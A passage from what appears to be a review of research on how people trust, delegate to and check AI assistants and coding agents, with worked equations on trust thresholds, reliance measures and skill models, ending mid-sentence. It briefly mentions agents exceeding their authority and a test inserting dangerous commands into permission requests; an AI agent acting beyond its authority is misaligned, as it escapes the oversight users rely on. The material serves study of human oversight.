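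Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the percentages show that the model can reproduce this behaviour, but not that it would predict how new operators would behave. Their sensitivity tests are more informative. In the condition with the 79% fit, removing the delay in trust ($s = 1$) still gives 77%, and assuming a perfectly transparent interface ($b_1 = 1$) gives 80%. But removing the threshold reduces the fit to 6%, and raising it from 0.27 to 0.7 reduces it to 4%. The behavioural data thus support the threshold much more strongly than slow-moving trust. (Removing both delays at once might matter more, but Gao and Lee varied one parameter at a time.) The evidence for slow-moving trust comes mainly from trust ratings, which correlated with the model's trust at between 0.73 and 0.90.

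The all-or-nothing choices produce a smooth S-shaped curve when averaged over many simulated operators. When trust equals self-confidence, the fitted curve gives a 61% probability of using the automation. This rises to 88% when trust is 0.3 higher and falls to 25% when it is 0.3 lower. Earlier experiments had found curves of the same shape.

### When the assistant gets worse

A case without noise shows how the delays add up. Suppose the analyst's self-confidence stays at 0.6, and her belief and trust both start at 0.9. The assistant's capability then drops to 0.3. With $b_1 = 2$, $s = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.27$, the equations give:

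| Step | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.30 | Assistant |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | Assistant |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Assistant |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.11 | Assistant |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.19 | Assistant |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.23 | Assistant |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.26 | Assistant |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.28 | Analyst |

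Her trust falls below her self-confidence at step 3, but she doesn't switch to manual work until step 7. Anyone who inferred her trust from the usage log at step 6 would wrongly conclude that she still trusted the assistant more than herself.

The threshold can also prevent a switch altogether. If capability had dropped to 0.35 instead of 0.3, her trust would have settled only 0.25 below her self-confidence. She would have kept using the assistant indefinitely, even though she knew it was worse than she was.

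### Why a false belief can last

Suppose an update restores the assistant's capability to 0.9 just after she stops using it. What she does next depends on whether she can still see its work. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe without using it, such as a radar display, from automation that reveals its capability only in use, such as the sorting function of a photocopier. Similarly, programmers can observe code suggestions that appear as they type, but they have to ask a chatbot a question to see what it can do.

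If the analyst still sees the assistant's answers while she works manually, her belief recovers quickly and she returns to using it seven steps later. If she doesn't see them, she can't learn that the assistant has improved, so her belief only drifts back toward its starting value. With $b_0 = 50$, the value Gao and Lee used, she needs about 150 steps to return. If her starting belief were 0.85, she would never return, because her trust would settle 0.25 above her self-confidence, just short of the threshold.

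A colleague who starts by working alone, with a belief of 0.5 and self-confidence of 0.6, never tries the assistant and so never discovers that it is right 90% of the time. Lee and See pointed out that undertrust is harder to correct than overtrust. People who overtrust the assistant keep using it, so those who notice its errors tend to discover that they trust it too much. Noise makes undertrust less persistent, because a random rise in trust can occasionally lead someone to try the assistant again.

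In a simulation by Gao and Lee, automation went through the same faults whether or not operators could observe it while working manually. After it recovered, the simulated operators returned to it sooner when they could observe it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust failed to recover fully in Lee and Moray's pump experiment, while people in other studies resumed using repaired automation without delay. Their own data couldn't test this explanation because every trial began under automatic control, so everyone kept seeing how the automation performed.

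The drift back to a starting belief is also an assumption. People might instead remember their last impression, and then the analyst would never return, whatever her starting belief. Varying $b_0$ improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three, so the experiment does little to settle the question.

### Whether people compare trust with self-confidence

Williams and colleagues tested the comparison directly in an online game where 340 people steered a penguin past obstacles for ten rounds. Before each round, participants chose whether to switch on an assistant that scaled their mouse movements, and after each round they rated their trust and self-confidence.

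The difference between the two ratings poorly predicted whether people turned the assistant on. Williams and colleagues measured predictive accuracy with the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen round with the assistant on scores higher than a randomly chosen round with it off. Guessing gives 0.5, the difference in ratings gave 0.58, and their model gave 0.72.

Their model treats trust and self-confidence as hidden variables that are each either high or low. When self-confidence was high, people used the assistant about 89% of the time if trust was high and 10% if it was low. When self-confidence was low, they used it about half the time whether trust was high or low. This conflicts with the comparison rule, which predicts that people are most likely to use the assistant when trust is high and self-confidence is low.

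The test favoured their model, though, which has 152 parameters and infers trust partly from reliance itself. The comparison rule used only the raw ratings and left out the 1994 equation's terms for past use and personal bias. The result is good evidence against simply subtracting one rating from the other, but not against Lee and Moray's full model.

Using the assistant may also raise trust in it. In a regression that accounted for self-confidence and performance, trust ratings were 29 points higher (out of 100) after rounds with the assistant on. However, people who already trusted it may have been more likely to switch it on.

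Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they accepted its output. They report in the abstract that self-confidence reduces reliance when those beliefs are held constant, but in the introduction that it has no predictive power once those beliefs are taken into account. At most, the experiment suggests that beliefs about the AI matter more than self-confidence.

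### Inferring reliance without ratings

Another approach infers trust from choices alone, without ratings. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) does this with a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few hidden states and behaves differently in each. The probabilities of moving between states depend on the current task and on what happened in the previous one.

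Researchers fitted a model with hidden states to the choices of 245 people who judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 20 cases with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer after each case. The model worked best with three hidden states. It predicted individual choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of accepting the advice.

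Li and colleagues also tested the model with parts removed. Predictions got worse when the last outcome could no longer affect trust, and also when it could no longer affect the choice directly. So a mistake by the AI seems to influence the next decision both through trust and directly. Larger penalties for errors made people 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in the same state.

The three states are labelled low, medium and high trust only because the researchers ranked them by how often people accepted the AI's recommendation. The model detects a tendency to accept recommendations that persists from one case to the next. This tendency could be trust, but a habit of accepting would produce the same pattern.

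Acceptance is ambiguous when people see the AI's recommendation before answering, because they might have given the same answer without it. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the participant will give the AI's answer in 60% of cases even if they ignore it.

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, separate agreement from reliance with a cognitive model. They asked 60 people to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories, with AI advice on three-quarters of the trials and none on the rest. From the trials without advice, the model estimates each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these the probability $q$ that the person would have classified a given image correctly alone. If the AI is right about that image, the probability that the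 person's final answer is also right is

$$q + (1-q)\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of switching to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. For example, if someone would get 60% of such images right alone and gets 80% right with advice, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model gives $\alpha$ a separate value for each combination of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy.

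To test these estimates, Tejeda and colleagues had another 75 people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which made switching directly observable. As in the estimates, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall.

Confidence here means confidence about a particular image, which may be why its effect is so clear. The analyst might be 70% sure of her answers on average, but 95% sure of one and 40% sure of the next. A single value of $C_t$ would miss most of the reason she keeps the first question and delegates the second.

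The method requires some trials without AI and assumes that people of equal skill would answer alike. It measures reliance well, but it treats each person's switching probabilities as fixed throughout the session, so it doesn't model how reliance changes. The hidden Markov model includes a rule for these changes but measures reliance less well.

### Fitting one person at a time

Models of the average user may hide differences in what drives each person's choices. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a separate 12-parameter model to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. In each model, trust, perceived risk and mental workload change gradually as the car passes construction zones. Each driver has a personal threshold for each of these variables, and uses the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold or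 if perceived risk is below its threshold.

In the fitted models, trust crossed its threshold at some point for nine drivers, and for three, only perceived risk did. Workload mattered for only one, perhaps because the drivers had no second task. The model doesn't include self-confidence, so the results don't show whether drivers compared the car with themselves.

The model correctly classified more than 80% of moments as automated or manual for 13 of the 16 drivers. For three of those 13, however, no threshold was ever crossed, so always guessing the same mode would have done as well. Jeevanandam and Jain then took the seven drivers whose data the model fitted best, re-estimated it from the first half of the drive, and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them and 67%, 41% and 36% for the others. A few minutes of data can be enough to personalise a model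 of reliance for some drivers, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

### Inertia and habit

People often keep delegating, or keep working alone, after their reasons for doing so have changed. Beliefs and trust that change slowly can explain some of this, even if past delegation itself has no effect on the current choice.

With a threshold, delegation depends on the analyst's past delegation as well as on current trust and self-confidence. Two analysts may both have trust of 0.7 and self-confidence of 0.6. If $\theta = 0.27$, neither has a strong enough preference to switch, so the one who used the assistant yesterday uses it again today, and the one who worked alone yesterday works alone again. Past delegation therefore belongs in the state, by the standard for state variables set out earlier. The carryover term $\phi$ in the 1994 equation implies the same.

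It is less clear whether this should be called a habit. A habit normally grows stronger with repetition, but $\theta$ and $\phi$ are constants, so an operator's hundredth use of the automation would add no more to their tendency to keep using it than their second. The effort of switching could produce a threshold without any habit. In Gao and Lee's data, each trial started in automatic mode, so operators who did nothing stayed in it. And $\phi$ might partly reflect lasting influences that the ratings didn't capture, such as a dislike of one particular controller.

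A better test would randomly assign people to start with or without an AI and vary how many tasks they do that way. Everyone, including those working alone, would see how well the AI performed. They would then rate their trust and self-confidence before choosing freely whether to use the AI. If people with equal ratings still chose differently depending on how they had started, and the difference grew with the number of tasks they had done that way, that would be good evidence of habit.

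### Delegating to AI agents

Letting an AI agent carry out a whole task, such as booking a trip, is a bigger step than accepting an answer. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 US adults each judged nine hypothetical uses of an agent, from household management to mental health. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, as did people who had already used AI for the task. Habit could explain the second result, but people who like delegating a task may also have been the first to try using AI for it.

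Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted less automation when they worried it would make an activity less fulfilling. Comparing trust with self-confidence doesn't account for this, since someone may believe that an agent would write a better birthday message and still want to write it themselves. But the study measured only stated preferences, so it can't show whether trust predicts what people actually delegate.

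People who delegate a task may still want to make the final decision. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.10 for drafting and sending an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. How much students wanted the agent to ask before acting was rated 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks. That rating was only 2.40 for checking a final assignment before submission, although the stakes were higher.

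Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others. But the email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the rest), so worse results may account for some of the drop in trust. The demand for approval is harder to explain by worse results. One participant had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. A model of delegation to agents may need two variables, one for how much work the user hands over and another for how much authority. The students had to use the agent for every task, so the study didn't measure whether trust affects the choice to delegate.

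Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed that choice more directly in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026). They gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to build a model of employee turnover with a coding agent. Beforehand, participants placed themselves on a five-point scale between leaving work to the agent and staying fully involved. Two researchers later rated each session on the same scale, and their ratings didn't align with the participants' own. Of the 12 participants with less data-science expertise, seven were less involved than they had said and none were more involved. However, the self-ratings were about participants' usual work, and the task was unfamiliar to several of them.

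Trust didn't predict delegation in any simple way either. The three participants with the highest scores for trust and comfort in delegating to AI all steered the agent closely as it built the model. The participant with the lowest score, a designer, left the model-building to the agent, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

This is roughly what Lee and Moray's comparison would predict. The three trusting participants were also experts, with good reason to rely on themselves, while the designer had little trust in the agent and even less confidence in doing the task alone. Across the whole sample, trust and expertise were correlated at 0.51. If trust encourages delegation and expertise discourages it, their effects would partly cancel out, and trust alone could predict very little even if people were comparing the agent with themselves. With 20 participants, Ma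 and colleagues can't separate the two effects. A larger study could, if it asked people how well they and the agent would each do the specific task, just before they decided how much of it to delegate.

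## Overreliance, complacency and how much users check

After handing over a question, the analyst still has to decide whether to check the answer. Suppose she and a colleague each give the assistant twelve questions on Monday. He checks six of the answers against the company accounts, while she accepts all twelve unchecked. If all the answers are right, both users have delegated and accepted equally, and their finished work looks the same. The difference would matter only if the assistant had made a mistake. A model therefore needs the checking rate $V_t$ as a separate variable, because delegation and acceptance alone don't determine it.

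Most experiments measure how people respond to wrong advice, which depends on checking but isn't the same thing.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two common ways of scoring reliance, each used in ten of them. The traditional way compares the advice with the user's final answer. Accepting wrong advice counts as overreliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as underreliance. The other way, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the answer the user gave before seeing any advice.

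Suppose the analyst answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, sees the assistant's answer to each, and then gives a final answer. She is right 70% of the time at first, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, she never changes her mind, which leaves six possible cases. (The numbers of times she switches are invented.)

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Questions | Traditional label | Before-and-after label |
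|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 630 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 28 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 42 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 216 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 54 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Overreliance | Not counted |

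The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 72/100 = 72% |
| Rejection of right advice | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 54/900 = 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | Correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) | 216/270 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) | 28/70 = 40% |
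| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ all initial disagreements | 258/340 = 76% |

Schemmer and colleagues object that the traditional measure counts coincidental agreement as reliance. In 30 of the 72 cases it classes as overreliance, the analyst had already made the same mistake. Without those cases, she abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 42 of 70 cases, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis list a third version, which divides the same 42 cases by all initial disagreements and gives 12%. The same person's behaviour can therefore count as 72%, 60% or 12% overreliance, so comparing percentages across studies makes little sense unless the studies use the same denominator.

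For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

If the analyst expects a company to grow by 4%, the assistant forecasts 8%, and she settles on 7%, the weight is 0.75. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. The weight measures how far she moved towards the advice, but not whether she was right to move.

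The same problem affects the other measures, because they all use hindsight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people's results with the best they could have achieved by combining the information in their own predictions and the AI's, and with the result of using either alone. The analyst was 87.4% accurate, below the 90% she would have reached by accepting every answer. By this standard she relied on the assistant too little, even though she accepted 72% of its wrong advice.

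None of these numbers measures how much the analyst checks, because she might reject an answer on a hunch or accept a wrong one after ten minutes of careful checking. Measuring $V_t$ requires a record of what she looked at, such as which documents she opened before accepting an answer.

### The attentional account of complacency

Research on how people monitor machines comes mostly from aviation and process control. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, and automation bias, which leads to errors of omission (failing to act because the system raised no alarm) and commission (following its wrong advice). Researchers had mostly studied the two problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention plays a central role in both.

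Their account begins with someone who supervises an automated task while doing other tasks by hand. The manual tasks suffer immediately if neglected, while the automated one usually doesn't, so the person shifts attention to the manual tasks. As long as the automation works, looking away does no visible harm, which encourages the person to do it more. When the automation fails, the person may not look at the relevant display, or may look without taking in what it shows. Noticing a failure can bring their attention back. The system's reliability and the person's workload and disposition all affect how far this process goes.

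The best-known evidence is a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between these levels every ten minutes for others.

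People using a system with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people using a system whose reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught malfunctions very efficiently with either system. Monitoring was therefore poor when people had other tasks to do and the automation's reliability was constant, not whenever they had automation.

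Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. This fits their account, because people who practise with a mostly reliable system also learn that they can usually skip checking without consequences. Practice with failures is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

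The attentional account implies that a state model should make the analyst's checking rate depend on her workload as well as her trust in the assistant. She might check half its answers on a quiet Monday and almost none when the quarterly accounts are due, even if she trusts it just as much.

### When leaving an answer unchecked is reasonable

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't watch all of them continuously, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show that people are complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often. Looking more often than that would also be a mistake.

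The analyst's case shows how to set such a standard. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs the pension fund 100, that a check has an 80% chance of catching an error, and that the check costs 2 in time. If $p$ is the assistant's error rate, a check saves $p \times 0.8 \times 100$ on average. It is worth making when

$$p \times 0.8 \times 100 > 2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.025.$$

So checking pays only if the assistant is wrong more than 2.5% of the time.

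| Error rate | Expected cost of accepting unchecked | Expected cost of checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.2 | Accept |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | Equal |
| 10% | 10.0 | 4.0 | Check |

An analyst who checks nothing will miss every error, which is the right approach when the error rate is 1% but complacent when it is 10%.

The objection also applies to the evidence for the attentional account. Checking takes time from other work, and that time is worth more when a person is busy. If its value rises from 2 to 10 before a deadline, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 2.5% to 12.5%, and an analyst whose assistant is wrong 10% of the time should stop checking. An ideal monitor would therefore also watch the gauges less while steering and managing fuel. The difference between 33% and 82% doesn't settle the matter either, because the constant and variable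 systems were about equally reliable on average, but a system whose reliability keeps changing deserves closer attention, since earlier experience is a worse guide to how it is working now.

This doesn't show that the participants were monitoring well. Missing two-thirds of the failures looks careless, and the attentional account could explain why people monitor less than they ideally would, as well as why they look away at all. But without a value for each task, we can't tell from the detection rates how much of the lost attention was a mistake.

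Bahner and colleagues came closer to meeting Moray and Inagaki's standard. They identified the system readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones participants opened. Participants opened fewer than they needed, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. This method measures checking directly, but full verification is the right standard only if it is worth the effort.

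### When the error rate changes unnoticed

To use the threshold, the analyst needs to know the assistant's error rate. In practice she has to estimate it, and much of her evidence comes from checking. Suppose the error rate is 1%, so she sensibly checks nothing. Then an update raises it to 10%. Each answer now costs the fund 10 on average, and checking would reduce that to 4. But she doesn't see the new errors, so she has no reason to start checking. Unless some come to light another way, the fund will keep losing an extra 6 per answer.

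A fall in the error rate is easier to notice than a rise. If the rate falls from 10% to 1%, an analyst who checks every answer will soon notice that she is finding very few errors, and she can check less often. But people who trust an AI and never check it may not learn when their trust is misplaced, just as the people we discussed earlier, who distrust an AI and never use it, may not learn when it has become reliable.

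Random spot checks can reveal a rise in the error rate at a small cost. If the analyst checks one answer in ten while the error rate is 1%, each check costs 2 and saves 0.8, so the policy costs her a net 0.12 per answer. If the error rate jumps to 10%, she will catch her first error after an average of 125 answers, or about ten working days if she delegates twelve questions a day. Catching one error is a good reason to check more for a while, though it doesn't prove that anything has changed, since she would also catch an error about once every 1,250 answers at the old rate.

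When the assistant changes over time, the best checking rate is therefore higher than the simple threshold implies, because a check helps the user judge future answers as well as correct the current one. The size of the increase depends on how often the assistant changes and how likely errors are to be noticed without checking.

### What language models change

Every term in the checking rule is harder to estimate with a language model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's outputs can be partly correct or subjective, which makes it unclear what accepting a wrong answer means. If the assistant writes the analyst a two-page summary that is 95% right but contains one false figure, the tables above have no row for accepting it.

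Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that models often state errors as fluently and confidently as facts. Such errors are harder to catch. If the analyst's chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 20%, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 10%. Each check is less likely to help, so a rational user would check less just when errors are most likely to get through. A tool that makes errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source page, could increase checking without asking users to be more careful.

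They also used three language models to search 1,339 cases in a public database of AI incidents for those in which people had relied on an AI without adequate checking. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, and they remained a substantial share of all incidents. Unchecked errors therefore do cause harm outside the laboratory, but we can't tell from these cases whether users are becoming less careful, because the database doesn't record how often people used AI without incident.

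### How users of coding agents approve and interrupt

Coding agents provide some of the best field data on checking. They write software and take actions such as running commands or deleting files, and they can ask the user to approve each action first. With each request, the user decides whether to check the action, and the product records the user's response.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used session records from the company's own agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it next stops. Anthropic attributes both differences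 to a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving every step to letting it work and intervening when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer monitoring. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who approves each step can also stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt.

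Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical prompt set off about 12 actions when the user seemed expert in the task and about five when the user seemed a novice. If the same were true of experienced and new users of the product, experienced users would interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions and new users about 1.0 times. This comparison is rough because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but it shows that the direction of the trend could depend on whether we measure interruptions per turn or per action.

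People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group. They kept using the product, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning. Following the same users over time would show how much each person changes.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic suggests that many people approve requests reflexively. However, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

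In a controlled experiment, a research company working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

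Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects, and under the checking rule, a smaller loss makes a check less worthwhile. Low stakes could explain why so few people refused the command, but not why the share who refused fell during a session, since the stakes stayed the same.

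The fall could come from habituation or from learning about the risk. Suppose a tester starts by expecting one request in 20 to be dangerous, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 20 requests. After $n$ safe requests, the Beta rule from earlier puts the expected rate at $1/(20+n)$. With the analyst's costs, reading the requests stops being worthwhile after 20 safe ones. Testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. An experiment could separate these explanations by placing the dangerous command at random and telling everyone how common such commands are. If refusals still fell as the session went on, learning about the risk would be a poor explanation.

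### Careful about code, less careful about actions

A model may need more than one checking rate even for a single user. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the finished code, so a later code review wouldn't reveal them. A model that used someone's code reviews to estimate how carefully they approve actions would often be wrong.

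Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or other concerning practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy use of agents could explain this, since heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. A survey at a single point in time can't show whether knowing about the risks makes developers more or less careful.

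Wu and colleagues also found that how much autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities, which supports treating supervision partly as a characteristic of the person. The activity still matters. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny depends on trust, task importance, time pressure and the consequences of an action. These factors correspond closely to the terms of the checking rule. Trust lowers the error rate a user expects, time pressure makes checking more burdensome, and importance and consequences raise the loss from a mistake.

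Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A system that stops asking after someone approves the same kind of command 30 times could be treating fatigue as consent.

Setting rules in advance may not avoid this problem. In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked fewer cases of the agent exceeding its authority than either user approval of each action or review by a model.

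Both surveys rely on self-reports. Salerno and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study in which developers reviewed code labelled as AI-written differently from how they intended to. Self-reports are therefore a weak measure of $V_t$. Approval logs are also weak, because they record the same click whether or not the user read the request.

### Making users answer first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. One made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, one made them wait for the AI's answer, and one showed the answer only on request. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and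 an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. Explanations that show similar examples or highlight important features had no clear effect; they give users something to check, but users can ignore them.

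Answering first also helps people decide which of the assistant's answers to check. Suppose the assistant is now right 98% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the analyst is still right 70% of the time. If she doesn't answer first, she should accept everything, because the assistant's 2% error rate is below the 2.5% threshold. If she does answer first, she will disagree with the assistant on 31% of questions. It will be wrong in 4.5% of those cases but only 0.9% of the time when they agree, so she should check the disagreements and accept the rest.

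However, checking only the disagreements brings a small net gain of about 0.5 per question after subtracting the effort of checking, which is a quarter of the effort of one check. If working out her own answer takes more effort than that, answering first isn't worth it for accuracy alone. This may be part of why people dislike answering first, because they delegated the question to avoid answering it. The case for answering first is stronger when mistakes are serious or when the person can form a useful first opinion quickly, as a doctor often can from a scan.

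In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, because the before-and-after measures require it. Answering first is also one of the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested as a way to reduce overreliance. People usually don't write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, so these experiments may underestimate how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes.

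## Equations for skill: practice, disuse and learning from AI output

An analyst who works out her own answer before looking at the assistant's gets some practice, even if her answer doesn't change the finished report, and probably gets more than one who only reads the assistant's answer. An equation for skill has to quantify that difference, which first requires a measure of skill that doesn't depend on which questions the analyst answered.

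### Ability, mastery and separate skills

So far skill has been the share of questions the analyst would get right alone. If she hands the easy questions to the assistant and keeps the hard ones, the share she gets right in her own work will fall even though she hasn't changed. Item response theory, a standard framework in educational testing, deals with this by putting a person's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$ on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

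$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}.$$

With an ability of 0.85, the analyst answers 70% of questions correctly at difficulty 0 and 46% at difficulty 1. If her unaided score drops from 14 to 9 out of 20 because the questions got harder, the model's estimate of her ability barely changes.

*Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018) describes the main extensions. One adds parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips. Another gives each person several abilities, usually letting strength in one make up for weakness in another. A third lets ability change over time, most simply as a random walk, where today's ability is yesterday's plus noise. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013) applies a model with changing ability to a large collection of reading tests. A random walk can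 follow a change in skill, but it can't explain the change or predict its direction.

Knowledge tracing, which comes from computer tutoring, treats a skill as something a person either has or hasn't mastered. The tutor keeps a probability of mastery, $L_t$, and updates it in two stages. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the equations. After a correct answer,

$$L_t' = \frac{L_t(1-s)}{L_t(1-s) + (1-L_t)\,g}, \qquad L_{t+1} = L_t'(1-f) + (1-L_t')\,\ell,$$

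where $s$ is the chance of a slip despite mastery, $g$ the chance of a correct guess without it, $\ell$ the chance of learning the skill at this step and $f$ the chance of forgetting it. (After a wrong answer, $s$ replaces $1-s$ and $1-g$ replaces $g$.) Suppose $L_t = 0.5$, $s = 0.1$, $g = 0.2$, $\ell = 0.1$ and $f = 0.02$. A correct answer raises the probability of mastery to 0.82, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.20.

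This inference fails if the analyst uses an AI assistant that the model doesn't account for. If she copies answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, she has a 90% chance of being right whether or not she has mastered the skill. The effective value of $g$ is then 0.9, and the tutor can't learn anything about her mastery from a correct answer. Pradhan and colleagues describe a precedent for handling this, a 2008 study of a reading tutor in which Beck and colleagues estimated the effects of help separately. They found that help raised the learning rate and also changed immediate performance through guessing.

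The standard version of knowledge tracing sets the forgetting rate $f$ to zero. *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) points out that once such a model infers that a student has learned a skill, even a long run of failures can't reverse that inference. Adding forgetting fixes this, and the chance of losing a skill then grows with each task that doesn't use it. With $f = 0.02$, someone who has mastered a skill has a 33% chance of losing it over 20 such tasks. The learning and forgetting rates are hard to estimate together, though. Rates of 0.10 and 0.02 lead to the same long-run mastery (83%) as rates of 0.05 and 0.01, so the two pairs can't be distinguished using only data from people whose mastery has already levelled off.

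Di Santi and Florida instead represent a person as a vector of six skills, each between 0 and 1. This suits AI use because people delegate selectively. An analyst who leaves every lookup to the AI but makes every forecast herself may get worse at lookups and better at forecasting, and a single skill value would average the two changes.

### Three terms

Di Santi and Florida distinguish tasks a person does alone from tasks done with AI. Each task makes a demand $r_j$ on skill $j$. After an unaided task that uses the skill,

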